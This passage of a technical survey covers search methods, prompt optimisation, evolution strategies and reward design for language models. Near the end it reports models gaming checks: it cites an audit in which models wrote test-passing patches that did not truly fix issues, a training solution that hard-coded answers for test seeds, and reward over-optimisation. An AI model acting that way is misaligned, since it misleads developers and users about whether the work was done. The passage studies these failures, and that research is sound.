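| Erdős minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| TriMul kernel on an H100, microseconds | Lower | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| AtCoder geometry contest | Higher | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder scheduling contest, millions | Higher | 847.7 | 772.4 | 848.4 |
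| Single-cell denoising | Higher | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The first two problems in the table are to find the tightest bound on a mathematical constant. TriMul is a low-level GPU program used in predicting protein structures. TTT-Discover beat best-of-25,600 on every problem in the table, but the margins varied widely. On the Erdős problem, independent sampling had already beaten the human record, whereas the best TriMul kernel it found took almost four times as long to run as the best human one. TTT-Discover didn't beat an earlier AlphaEvolve result on a second autocorrelation inequality, and on another kernel task it did not significantly improve on the best human submission.

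An ablation on TriMul separates the effects of reusing solutions and training the model:

| Training | Starting solutions | Best runtime, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | No reuse (best-of-25,600) | 5,352 |
| Expected reward | No reuse | 5,329 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | No reuse | 5,274 |
| None | PUCT | 2,061 |
| Expected reward | PUCT | 1,986 |
| Entropic, constant β | PUCT | 1,484 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | Usually the best so far, sometimes another | 1,329 |
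| Entropic, adaptive β | PUCT | 1,203 |

Reusing earlier solutions accounts for most of the gain. Training achieved almost nothing when every attempt started from scratch, and ordinary training on expected reward added little to reuse. The entropic objective reduced the runtime by about 40% compared with reuse alone. Each row comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance. Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that more tuning might have improved the weaker versions.

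Later comparisons give mixed evidence on whether training helps. *HARNESSTTT* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists published results for TTT-Discover and SimpleTES, a search method with a frozen model. SimpleTES is ahead on six of the seven problems they share, including the Erdős problem, but the budgets weren't matched. In *CURIO*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) used equal numbers of rollouts on smaller Qwen3 models and found that TTT-Discover did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on mathematical problems, mostly by small margins. Training seems to help at a fixed number of rollouts, but a well-designed search with a frozen model can come close.

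### Rewarding unfamiliar choices

TTT-Discover can abandon a new idea too early. Of the 64 revisions of a solution, only the two with the highest rewards enter the archive. A new design that scores 0.3 at first is discarded if two other revisions score 0.8, even if a few more revisions would have made it the best. Training then makes the model less likely to produce that design again.

CURIO, the method of Feng and colleagues, adds a curiosity bonus to the training signal. A small network learns to predict how the policy's internal state will change after each token. The bonus grows with the network's prediction error and is negative when the error is small. It applies only where the policy sampled a token other than its most likely one, and its weight decreases during training.

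Feng and colleagues gave CURIO and TTT-Discover 25,600 rollouts each and averaged the results over three runs. CURIO did better on five of six mathematical tasks with models of 8, 14 and 235 billion weights, and the methods tied on the sixth. Most improvements were small. The largest was on a matrix-construction task with the 235-billion-weight model, where the score rose from 0.785 to 0.928.

The comparison probably favours CURIO somewhat, because Feng and colleagues chose the bonus weight for most tasks using results on those same tasks. They also don't report how much results varied between runs. The evidence that CURIO explores more ideas is weak. The diversity measure compares programs only by their length, number of lines and the characters they use, so renaming variables and adding comments would raise it.

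### Training a small model to direct a larger one

In *Evolving in Thought Space*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) train only a small "guidance" model. It reads a summary of an earlier solution and proposes a change in plain language, which a larger, frozen model then implements in code. A run has 30 updates, each using eight solutions and 16 proposals per solution, for a total of 3,840 rollouts.

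With an 8-billion-weight guide and GLM-5.2 as the frozen model, the method scored 91.89 on a shape-packing task, compared with 89.10 for the best human and 83.72 for TTT-Discover with gpt-oss-120b. Much of the lead over TTT-Discover came from the stronger frozen model. With gpt-oss-120b as the frozen model, the method scored 83.19, slightly below TTT-Discover, but the run cost about $120 instead of $283. Training the guide also helped, raising the score with GLM-5.2 from 84.85 to 91.89. The 8-billion-weight model scored 41.63 when trained to write complete solutions itself.

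Ma and colleagues' HarnessTTT trains one model to write the *harness* for a second, frozen model. A harness contains the instructions, tools and control rules that the frozen model uses while it searches, such as a program that checks whether circles overlap or a rule for restarting after a stall. Using 9-billion-weight models, HarnessTTT beat OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, on all 11 tasks when both methods used the same frozen model. On the Erdős problem, it reached 0.380919, better than the human record but worse than TTT-Discover, which used a much larger model.

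| Method | What it trains | Sampling budget for one problem |
|---|---|---|
| TTT-Discover | The model that writes solutions | 25,600 rollouts |
| CURIO | The same model, plus a small predictor | 25,600 rollouts |
| Guidance model | An 8- or 14-billion-weight guide | 3,840 proposals, each carried out by a frozen model |
| HarnessTTT | A 9-billion-weight harness writer | 640 harnesses, each with up to 20 tests of solutions |

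The units differ, so the smallest number doesn't mean the least computation. One HarnessTTT run can revise and test a program 20 times. Ma and colleagues compared the approaches at 320 rollouts on two problems. Training the harness writer gave better results than training the model that solves the problem, and reached them sooner. But 320 rollouts are only about 1% of TTT-Discover's usual budget, and each result came from a single run, so the experiment is weak evidence about which approach is better at full scale.

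### When search beats independent sampling

Search has its largest advantage over independent sampling when a solution needs several improvements in sequence and the score rises after each one. Suppose a program needs three improvements, and the model finds each with probability 0.1 per attempt. With independent sampling, a single sample must contain all three, which takes about 1,000 attempts on average. A search that saves every improvement needs about 30. TriMul is this kind of problem, because removing each bottleneck makes the kernel measurably faster.

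With a pass/fail reward, the saved failures all score zero, so the scores don't show which one is closest to success. Yuksekgonul and colleagues limit TTT-Discover to graded rewards for this reason. Unless a partial test, such as the share of unit tests passed, can measure progress, independent sampling is the better default. It also runs entirely in parallel. In the experiments of Gideoni and colleagues, the simple methods took one to three hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten.

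A search that follows the scores will keep revising the best early design, even when another design could eventually score higher. For example, if one design starts at 0.8 and can reach 0.85, while another starts at 0.3 and can reach 1.0, the search will focus on the first. A rising best score can hide this problem, so it helps to record how many of the top solutions descend from the same early program. If nearly all of them do and the score has stalled, starting over is a better use of the remaining budget than more revisions.

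Restarts produce several finished programs, and their scores during the search are a poor guide for choosing among them. *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) divides a budget of 200 programs among up to ten separate runs and compares the winners on new test cases. The winners' ranking on these cases differed several times from their ranking during the search. Pelleriti and colleagues found larger reversals in programming contests. On one problem, two systems both improved their public scores, but on the hidden tests one gained 1,606 rating points and the other lost 1,610.

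## Optimising prompts and weights without backpropagation

Evolutionary search with a frozen model improves the solution to one problem, whereas a better prompt improves the answers to every later question. Finding a better prompt doesn't require a gradient either. An optimiser can treat the whole system as a black box that takes a prompt or a complete set of weights and returns the average reward over a collection of questions. Each test gives only a noisy estimate of that average, so the results depend heavily on how a method allocates its tests.

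### Choosing among a fixed set of prompts

Suppose a team has 16 candidate prompts and wants the one with the highest success rate. In bandit terms, each prompt is an arm, and running it on a random question is one pull. In an offline test, wrong answers do no harm and only the final choice matters, so the problem is *best-arm identification*. Much of bandit theory deals instead with *regret*, the reward lost during the trials by not always pulling the best arm. Regret matters when the trials are answers to real customers.

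Getting the most correct answers during the trials and identifying the better prompt require different ways of dividing the trials. For example, with 200 trials and two prompts that succeed 60% and 50% of the time, running 180 trials on the better prompt and 20 on the other gives 118 correct answers on average, compared with 110 for an equal split. But the equal split identifies the better prompt about 92% of the time and the uneven split only about 80%, because 20 trials are too few to measure the weaker prompt accurately.

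*Successive halving* gives all remaining prompts the same number of trials in each round and then drops the worse half. With 16 prompts and 320 trials, it has four rounds of 80 trials:

| Round | Prompts left | New trials per prompt | Total trials per remaining prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 35 |
| 4 | 2 | 40 | 75 |

Equal allocation would give every prompt 20 trials. If the two finalists have success rates of 70% and 60%, comparing them on 75 trials each picks the better one about 90% of the time, while 20 trials each does so about 75% of the time. But early elimination may remove a good prompt. A prompt with a 70% success rate gets at most two of its first five questions right 16% of the time. Using the same questions for every prompt reduces this risk, because no prompt is then tested on harder questions than the others.

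Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*, apply such methods to prompts under the name TRIPLE. They tested 30 prompts with 150 trials in total on each of 12 tasks, which were neither too easy nor too hard for the choice of prompt to matter. With both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, successive halving chose prompts with an average relative gain in accuracy of 15% over those chosen by equal allocation. It also beat UCB, a standard method for minimising regret, by 5% and 6% respectively. UCB always tries the prompt with the highest average so far plus a bonus for having had few trials. Most of the gain therefore came from dividing trials unequally among prompts, and less from aiming to identify the best prompt rather than to minimise regret.

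The advantage disappears when trials are plentiful. With 30 trials per prompt instead of five, all the methods chose about equally good prompts.

When there are more prompts than trials, some prompts cannot be tested, so the method must estimate their quality from similar ones. TRIPLE converts each prompt to an embedding. One version groups similar prompts, finds the best group and searches within it. Another trains a small model to predict a prompt's score from its embedding and uses the predictions to decide which prompts to drop. With 150 prompts and 100 trials on GPT-3.5, the two versions beat Bayesian optimisation, an earlier method based on embeddings, by 21% and 28%.

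### Writing new prompts from transcripts

Selection can't find a prompt that nobody has written. GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), the method that Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) present in *GEPA*, has a language model write new ones. It splits the training questions into a feedback set and a validation set and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the current pool and run it on a few feedback questions.
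2. Collect the transcripts, including the model's reasoning and tool calls, along with the scores and any messages from the evaluator, such as compiler errors.
3. Give all this to a language model, which diagnoses in words what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same questions. If its average score is higher, test it on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

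When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set. If the system uses several prompts, GEPA revises them in turn.

One system in the experiments answers questions that require several documents. It searches once, summarises the results and writes a second search query. The original prompt for the second query was a single sentence naming the inputs and the output. GEPA's version explains that the second search should look for what the first one missed. Its example is a summary that gives the population of a small parish when the question asks about the wider region, so the second query should name the region. This information is clear from a transcript but not from a score of zero.

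The name's second half refers to how GEPA picks the prompt to revise. Suppose three prompts have these scores on four validation questions:

| Prompt | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

GEPA drops R because P does at least as well on every question and better on question 3. It keeps Q because no other prompt solves question 4. P has the top score, alone or tied, on three questions and Q on two, so GEPA revises P with probability 3/5 and Q with probability 2/5. Always revising the prompt with the best average would lose whatever Q does right. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, GEPA's rule raised the average score from 48.8 to 61.3. Always revising the best prompt reached 54.9, and keeping the top four prompts reached 54.0.

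### Does GEPA beat training the weights?

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, using the same Qwen3 model and 24,000 rollouts per task for GRPO:

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (fact checking with several documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
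| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

The abstract reports that GEPA outperforms GRPO by 6% on average (six percentage points) with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. The factor of 35 comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its final prompt after 678 rollouts. Over the whole search, GEPA used about a sixth as many rollouts as GRPO on average. Most of those were for validation, so even fewer supplied feedback.

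Nearly all of the six-point advantage comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, where a few sentences of advice on what to search for improve results a great deal. On the other four tasks, GEPA's average lead is less than a point, and it lost by six points on AIME. GRPO also did surprisingly poorly, gaining one point on HotpotQA and losing one on IFBench after 24,000 rollouts. These runs trained only a small set of added weights, although Agrawal and colleagues report a similar result when GRPO trained all of the model's weights. They also note that other projects have used up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. The comparison is good evidence that GEPA learns faster when rollouts are scarce and a written rule can fix the errors, but not that GRPO would still be behind with more rollouts.

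Another difference is that GRPO received only scores, whereas GEPA also received transcripts and evaluator messages. The rollout count excludes calls to the model that revises the prompts. In this experiment that model was Qwen3 itself, so GEPA's gains didn't come from a stronger teacher. Other projects do use a stronger teacher. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), for example, frontier models such as GPT-5.2 revised the prompts of a 30-billion-weight model. That project limited GEPA to 1,000 evaluations in total, fewer than the 1,024 outputs in a single batch of one of its reinforcement learning runs.

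GEPA also works on models whose weights are private. It raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average on the same six tasks from 53.0 to 65.2. Prompts that GEPA developed on Qwen3 raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average to 62.0 when used unchanged, which means that much of what GEPA had learned was about the tasks rather than specific to one model.

Some of the gains from prompt optimisation come from how answers are presented. In a single optimisation run reported in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on 500 competition problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt told the model to write only the final answer after its reasoning and to use the answer key's format, so answers that had nearly matched the key now matched it exactly. It also shortened the average output from 1,104 tokens to 727. These improvements are useful, but they don't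 show that the model got better at mathematics.

Prompts can also overfit to their training tasks. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) used GEPA on an agent that works in a terminal. The prompt grew from five lines to 103 after the first set of tasks and 195 after the second, mostly through added lessons about individual tasks. It contained details specific to the first set and worsened performance on new tasks. Overfitting is easier to find in a prompt than in weights because a person can read the prompt.

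### Choosing what the reviser reads

A prompt revision that helps on three questions may not help on the rest. *AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined 458 revised prompts that had passed GEPA's three-question test. Only 233 of them beat the prompt they came from on the full validation set. The correlation between improvement on the three questions and on the full set was 0.08.

The AdaGEPA modification replaces at most one of the three feedback questions with one that targets a known weakness of the prompt. For example, if a task involves tracking what a user wants from a service, and past results show that the model often misreads the user's intent with the current prompt, AdaGEPA may pick a question that tests this. It chooses the question using stored results, so the choice takes no extra model calls. Replacing all three questions sped up early progress, but the gain didn't last,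 and replacing one at random brought no benefit.

With equal budgets, AdaGEPA's final validation scores on six benchmarks were 0.7 to 3.0 points higher than GEPA's, averaged over five runs. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment twice on the dialogue benchmark, and the original 2.5-point final lead disappeared (−0.4 points over five runs and 0.0 over ten). At half the budget, AdaGEPA was still ahead by 1.8 and 1.6 points in the repeats. On that benchmark, better-chosen feedback seems to speed up the search without improving the final prompt.

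GEPA spends most of its rollouts on validation, so another way to save rollouts is to validate less. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) cut full validations from 30 to 20, and at least one of its variants still beat GEPA in seven of ten model-dataset combinations.

### Evolution strategies

The same black-box approach can change a model's weights. An *evolution strategy* adds random noise to all the weights, measures the altered model's average reward, and repeats this with new noise. It then moves the original weights towards the noise that produced high rewards and away from the noise that produced low ones.

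The formula follows from the derivation of the policy gradient, with the random choice moved from the tokens to the weights. Let F(w) be the average reward of a model with weights w. The altered weights are w = θ + σε, where θ is the current set of weights, ε is a list of independent standard normal numbers, one per weight, and σ sets the size of the noise. The quantity to increase is the average reward of the altered models,

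F_σ(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)].

The altered weights follow a normal distribution p(w | θ) centred on θ, so the score-function formula gives

∇F_σ(θ) = E[F(w) · ∇ log p(w | θ)].

For a normal distribution, log p(w | θ) is −‖w − θ‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to θ is (w − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. Therefore

∇F_σ(θ) = (1/σ) · E[F(θ + σε) · ε].

With N altered models and rewards R₁ to R_N, the gradient estimate is the average of Rᵢεᵢ, divided by σ. Averaging over the noise smooths out the jumps in F, so F need not be differentiable, but the formula therefore estimates the gradient of the smoothed reward F_σ rather than that of F.

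A model with two weights shows how this works. To keep the numbers simple, let the noise be +1 or −1:

| Altered model | Noise on weight 1 | Noise on weight 2 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | 0.26 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | 0.14 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 0.10 |

The average of reward times noise is 0.08 for weight 1 and 0.02 for weight 2. The update therefore increases both weights, with weight 1 increasing four times as much as weight 2.

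### Two kinds of noise

Every sampled token adds noise to a policy gradient estimate. An evolution strategy samples noise only once for each altered model, which can then generate the most likely token at every step, so longer outputs add no further randomness. This helps when a single reward arrives after thousands of tokens.

The disadvantage is that each reward provides much less information about the weights. Backpropagation shows how every weight affects the probability of a sampled output. An evolution strategy gets one number per altered model and can't tell which of several billion random changes were responsible for it. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, calculate how far the resulting noise moves the model. If the weights had no effect on the reward, the expected squared distance from the starting weights after T updates would be

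α²Td/N,

where α is the step size, d is the number of weights and N is the number of altered models per update, called the *population*. In one of their experiments, with α = 0.00075, N = 30, four billion weights and 100 updates, this predicts a distance of 87. The measured distance was also 87, compared with 1 for GRPO. Almost all of the movement was a random walk.

Training can still work because most directions in weight space hardly affect the reward. The random steps move the model far in those directions without changing its answers much, while the small useful part of each update accumulates.

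### The first results with billions of weights

Earlier evolution strategies typically used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million weights, so few researchers expected the method to work on language models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained every weight in models with up to eight billion parameters, using a population of only 30. To save memory, their program stores the random seed for each altered model instead of the noise. It regenerates the noise layer by layer, adds it to the weights, runs the model, and then subtracts the same noise. It also normalises the rewards in each population to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

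The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to reach a target number using arithmetic. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Every method used the same number of evaluations. The evolution strategy kept the same settings for all models, while PPO and GRPO had a small search for good settings on each. The GRPO column shows results for groups of 30:

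| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7% | 14.2% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2% | 35.3% | 38.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

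The evolution strategy did best on every model. The result is most interesting for the smallest model, which almost never succeeds and so gives a policy gradient almost nothing to learn from. Random changes to the weights can produce a model that succeeds a little more often, which the next update can improve further.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, tried to reproduce the comparison and got the opposite result. They used the same evolution-strategy code but a different implementation of GRPO. GRPO scored higher in seven of eight combinations of model and task, usually by three or four points. On Countdown with the 1-billion-weight Llama model, the evolution strategy scored 15.2%, close to the earlier paper's 16.8%, but GRPO scored 37.6%, compared with 13.0% in the earlier paper. For that model at least, the evolution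 strategy's advantage in 2025 seems to have come from a weak GRPO baseline. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in implementation, settings or evaluation may explain the discrepancy.

### The dispute over forgetting

Qiu and colleagues also trained a model to give short answers and measured its KL divergence from the original model. At similar rewards, the evolution strategy's divergence was about half of GRPO's, although the evolution strategy used no KL penalty. A small divergence suggests that the model has kept its other abilities, but they did not test those abilities separately.

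Abdi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on 200 Countdown puzzles, using either an evolution strategy or GRPO, and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. With the evolution strategy, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. The evolution strategy also moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO did, and they attribute the forgetting to this distance.

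Hoy and colleagues found that how much an evolution strategy damages earlier skills depends on the length of training. They trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on four tasks in sequence, with 200 questions per task. With 300 updates per task, the damage was clear. With 100, they describe the strategy as comparatively stable, but in their repeated runs Countdown accuracy fell from 74.5% just after training on that task to 64.9% after the other three, with large differences between runs. With GRPO, it rose from 69.2% to 70.5%. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, however, the evolution strategy gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

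In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute that moving the weights far from their starting values causes forgetting. They trained three models for two passes through the much larger GSM8K mathematics set. The evolution strategy moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO, yet it raised average pass@32 on five other tasks by 0.2 to 2.2 points, depending on the model. GRPO lowered it for all three models. They then reset every weight that had changed only slightly to its original value. Performance on the training task stayed broadly the same until they had undone most of the changes. They attribute the earlier forgetting to overfitting on a small training set.

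The three experiments are compatible if the damage comes from continuing to train on a few hundred examples. They also used different measures of forgetting, and a model can lose some accuracy on a knowledge test while its chance of solving a reasoning problem in 32 attempts stays the same. None of them involved training on several large datasets in sequence, which would be the best test of whether the method suits continual learning. Until then, it is sensible to stop training when the target score levels off and to test other abilities along the way. By the distance formula, doubling the population halves the squared distance of the random walk and halving the step size quarters it, though smaller steps also slow learning.

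### One attempt or many

Ba and colleagues matched the computation of the two methods, with 32 altered models per update for the evolution strategy and groups of eight for GRPO. The GSM8K rows below are averages over the three models and six tasks. The other rows are for a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model, which trained on harder mathematics and took four mathematics tests:

| Training data | Method | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@32 |
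|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 48.4% | 76.6% | 80.6% |
| GSM8K | GRPO | 50.3% | 75.6% | 79.5% |
| GSM8K | Evolution strategy | 49.0% | 77.5% | 81.5% |
| Harder mathematics | None | 47.7% | 73.5% | 77.4% |
| Harder mathematics | GRPO | 52.9% | 74.7% | 78.0% |
| Harder mathematics | Evolution strategy | 49.9% | 75.0% | 78.9% |

GRPO improved pass@1 more, while the evolution strategy improved pass@16 and pass@32 more. The difference was clearest after training on GSM8K, where GRPO fell below the untrained model on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. GRPO's outputs also became less varied, while those of the evolution strategy stayed about as varied as before. On the harder mathematics, the evolution strategy led by less than a point on pass@32, and on one of the four tests its lead was one problem out of 30. The evolution strategy also did not always improve pass@1, which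 fell slightly for the 7-billion-weight model, even on GSM8K. Ba and colleagues note that *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) also finds higher pass@k with evolution strategies than with reinforcement learning.

Ba and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Suppose two altered models solve a problem 10% and 50% of the time. If each makes one attempt, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%, whereas two attempts by a model with the average rate of 30% have a 51% chance. A varied population therefore finds more solutions. But training produces a single model at the centre of the population, and the proof has to assume that the update transfers the advantage to that model.

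Using one method after the other can combine their strengths. On the harder mathematics problems, using the evolution strategy for the first half of the updates and GRPO for the second half gave a pass@1 of 52.3% and a pass@32 of 79.2%. The pass@1 was close to the best result, and the pass@32 was higher than either method achieved alone.

Ba and colleagues also tested the effect of population size. After 300 updates on GSM8K, using a population of 16 instead of 64 lowered the reward by 0.035 for a 0.5-billion-weight model, but by only 0.003 for a 3-billion-weight model. Larger models seem to need smaller populations, at least within this range.

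### What each method needs

| Method | Access | Memory | Evaluations in the experiments | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successive halving | The model's outputs and a pool of prompts | No more than running the model | 150 for 30 prompts | A score |
| GEPA and AdaGEPA | The model's outputs and a second model, or the same one, to write revisions | No more than running the model | About 560 to 7,000 | A score, transcripts and preferably the evaluator's messages |
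| Evolution strategy | The weights | The weights plus noise for one layer at a time | 600,000 for 100 updates | A score |
| GRPO | The weights and a training engine | Also gradients, optimiser state and stored activations | About 40,000 | A score |

The last two rows compare 100 updates of the evolution strategy with GRPO on one task from Hoy and colleagues' experiments. The evolution strategy generated 15 times as many outputs, but each took a quarter as much computation because there was no backward pass. They estimate that it used 3.7 times as much computation in total, and 11 times as much with 300 updates. The evolution strategy is therefore most attractive when memory is the bottleneck, or when the model succeeds too rarely for GRPO to learn.

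The success of prompt optimisation depends mainly on whether the errors have a cause that can be put into words. A compiler message or a failed checklist item gives the reviser a specific fault to correct. If the evaluator returns only 0 or 1, the reviser has to infer the fault from the transcript and may invent a rule that doesn't hold for other questions. The full validation set is used to catch such rules, so shrinking it too much is risky even though evaluating on it uses most of the budget.

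## Building and testing the reward

Every method so far, from best-of-n to evolution strategies, raises whatever score it is given without having to differentiate it. The reward can therefore come from a compiler, a measured running time or a person's opinion, but these methods don't ensure that it is correct. If the reward comes from a broken test, the policy gradient still trains the policy to pass that test.

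### Five sources of reward

| Source | Cost of one more score | Noise | Coverage | How a bad output can score well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Time to run the code | Low | Only the cases that somebody wrote a test for | Handling the tested inputs as special cases, or changing the tests |
| Exact-answer checker | Almost nothing | Low, except for answers in an unexpected format | Questions with a known answer, but not the reasoning | A lucky guess |
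| Learned reward model | One pass through a network | Consistent, but with systematic errors | Any text, most reliably text like its training data | Features that the reward model overrates |
| Model judge | A short text from a language model | Verdicts vary with the wording of the prompt | Anything a prompt can describe | Persuasive explanations and misleading comments |
| People | Highest | Raters disagree | Anything they have time to examine | Fluent, confident mistakes |

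Bias in a reward is often a bigger problem than noise. Averaging more ratings reduces the effect of random disagreement between raters, but it doesn't remove a bias they all share, such as favouring long answers. Unit tests have little noise, but they can accept the same wrong program every time.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often language models succeeded when they tried to write patches that would pass the tests for 49 real software issues without fixing them properly. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the issues, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. These figures include patches that behaved differently from the reference fix in any way, even if the difference was harmless. The rates were 8.2% and 21.8% for patches that behaved differently on inputs the issue describes.

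Wrong patches had also entered training data. Another project had fine-tuned a coding model on solutions chosen because they passed their tests. Rajan examined 873 of these solutions, and a language model that reviewed them judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. One contained a table of stored answers for the random seeds that the tests used.

Model judges and model-written tests also need checking. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests to catch the wrong patches, 61.9% of the tests also rejected the reference fix. After a filter removed those tests, a judge claimed in 42 checkable cases that a test would catch a particular wrong patch, and running the test showed that the judge was wrong in 16 of them. When running a program can settle a question, doing so is safer than asking a judge. The model calls for auditing the 49 issues cost less than $15, far less than a training run.

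Developers usually use a learned reward model for qualities that no program can check. Lambert describes training with one as more complex than imitating good answers, partly because the data are noisier.

### How a 1% error grows

Suppose a checker passes every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the model is right with probability p, the share of passing answers that are wrong is

0.01(1 − p) / (p + 0.01(1 − p)).

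| Success rate p | Wrong answers among those that pass |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 20% | 4% |
| 5% | 16% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

The same checker is therefore adequate for easy prompts but nearly useless for very hard ones. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning on prompts with a success rate of 0.1% would mostly train the model on wrong answers that the checker accepted.

For a single prompt, this share is the same for every n, because best-of-n picks at random among the samples that pass. For a collection of prompts, it rises with n. Suppose the model solves half of the prompts 20% of the time and never solves the other half:

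| n | Prompts with a passing answer | Prompts answered correctly | False share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 10.0% | 8% |
| 10 | 49.9% | 43.4% | 13% |
| 100 | 81.7% | 48.1% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 48.1% | 52% |

Increasing the number of samples from 10 to 100 raises the measured success rate by 32 percentage points but the real success rate by less than five. With 10 samples, almost every solvable prompt already has a passing answer, so nearly all further passes are false positives on the unsolvable prompts.

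Training can also raise the error rate. The 1% is an average over the wrong answers that the model writes at the start. If the wrong answers that pass share a feature, such as a format that confuses the checker, training makes that feature more common. On a prompt with a success rate of 0.1%, false passes start out ten times as common as true ones. As the toy case showed, gradient ascent favours the more common of two equally rewarded answers.

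### Over-optimising a proxy

Over-optimisation occurs when pushing a proxy reward higher makes the outputs worse. Suppose a reward model ranks outputs well, except that it gives the top score to one worthless output in 1,000. Best-of-10 returns a worthless output 1% of the time, and best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time. As the number of samples grows, the average score keeps rising, but the real quality rises and then falls.

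Normally distributed scoring errors do less damage. If they vary as much as the outputs' true quality, the highest-scoring of 100 outputs appears to be 3.5 standard deviations above average quality but is really 1.8 above it. The score exaggerates the improvement twofold, but drawing more samples still improves the output selected.

The best-known measurements of reward over-optimisation come from the 2022 scaling experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which used a large reward model in place of human raters to give every output a "true" reward. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) summarises the findings of this line of work. Optimising against the true reward increased it in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, so doubling the gain took four times the divergence. When the policy was optimised against a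 proxy, moving further from the reference policy could lower the true reward.

### Soft best-of-n

One remedy is to follow the proxy less strictly. *Soft best-of-n* draws n outputs and returns output i with probability

exp(αR̂ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(αR̂ⱼ),

where R̂ is the proxy reward and α sets how strongly the choice depends on it. At α = 0 the method picks a sample at random, and as α grows it becomes ordinary best-of-n. With α = 5, four outputs that score 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 have probabilities of 68%, 25%, 6% and 1%.

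Aminian and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from the reference policy is at most

log( n / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−α)) ).

This never exceeds α, however large n is. The corresponding limit for ordinary best-of-n, log n, keeps growing.

For ordinary best-of-n, the bound on how far the expected true reward falls short of the maximum depends on the reward model's largest error on any output. For soft best-of-n, it depends on an average error that gives more weight to large errors as α grows, plus a term log(C)/α that accounts for sometimes rejecting the best sample. 1/C is the probability that the reference policy produces one of the truly best outputs. Ordinary best-of-n has the better bound when the reward model is perfect, but an intermediate α can be better when it is flawed.

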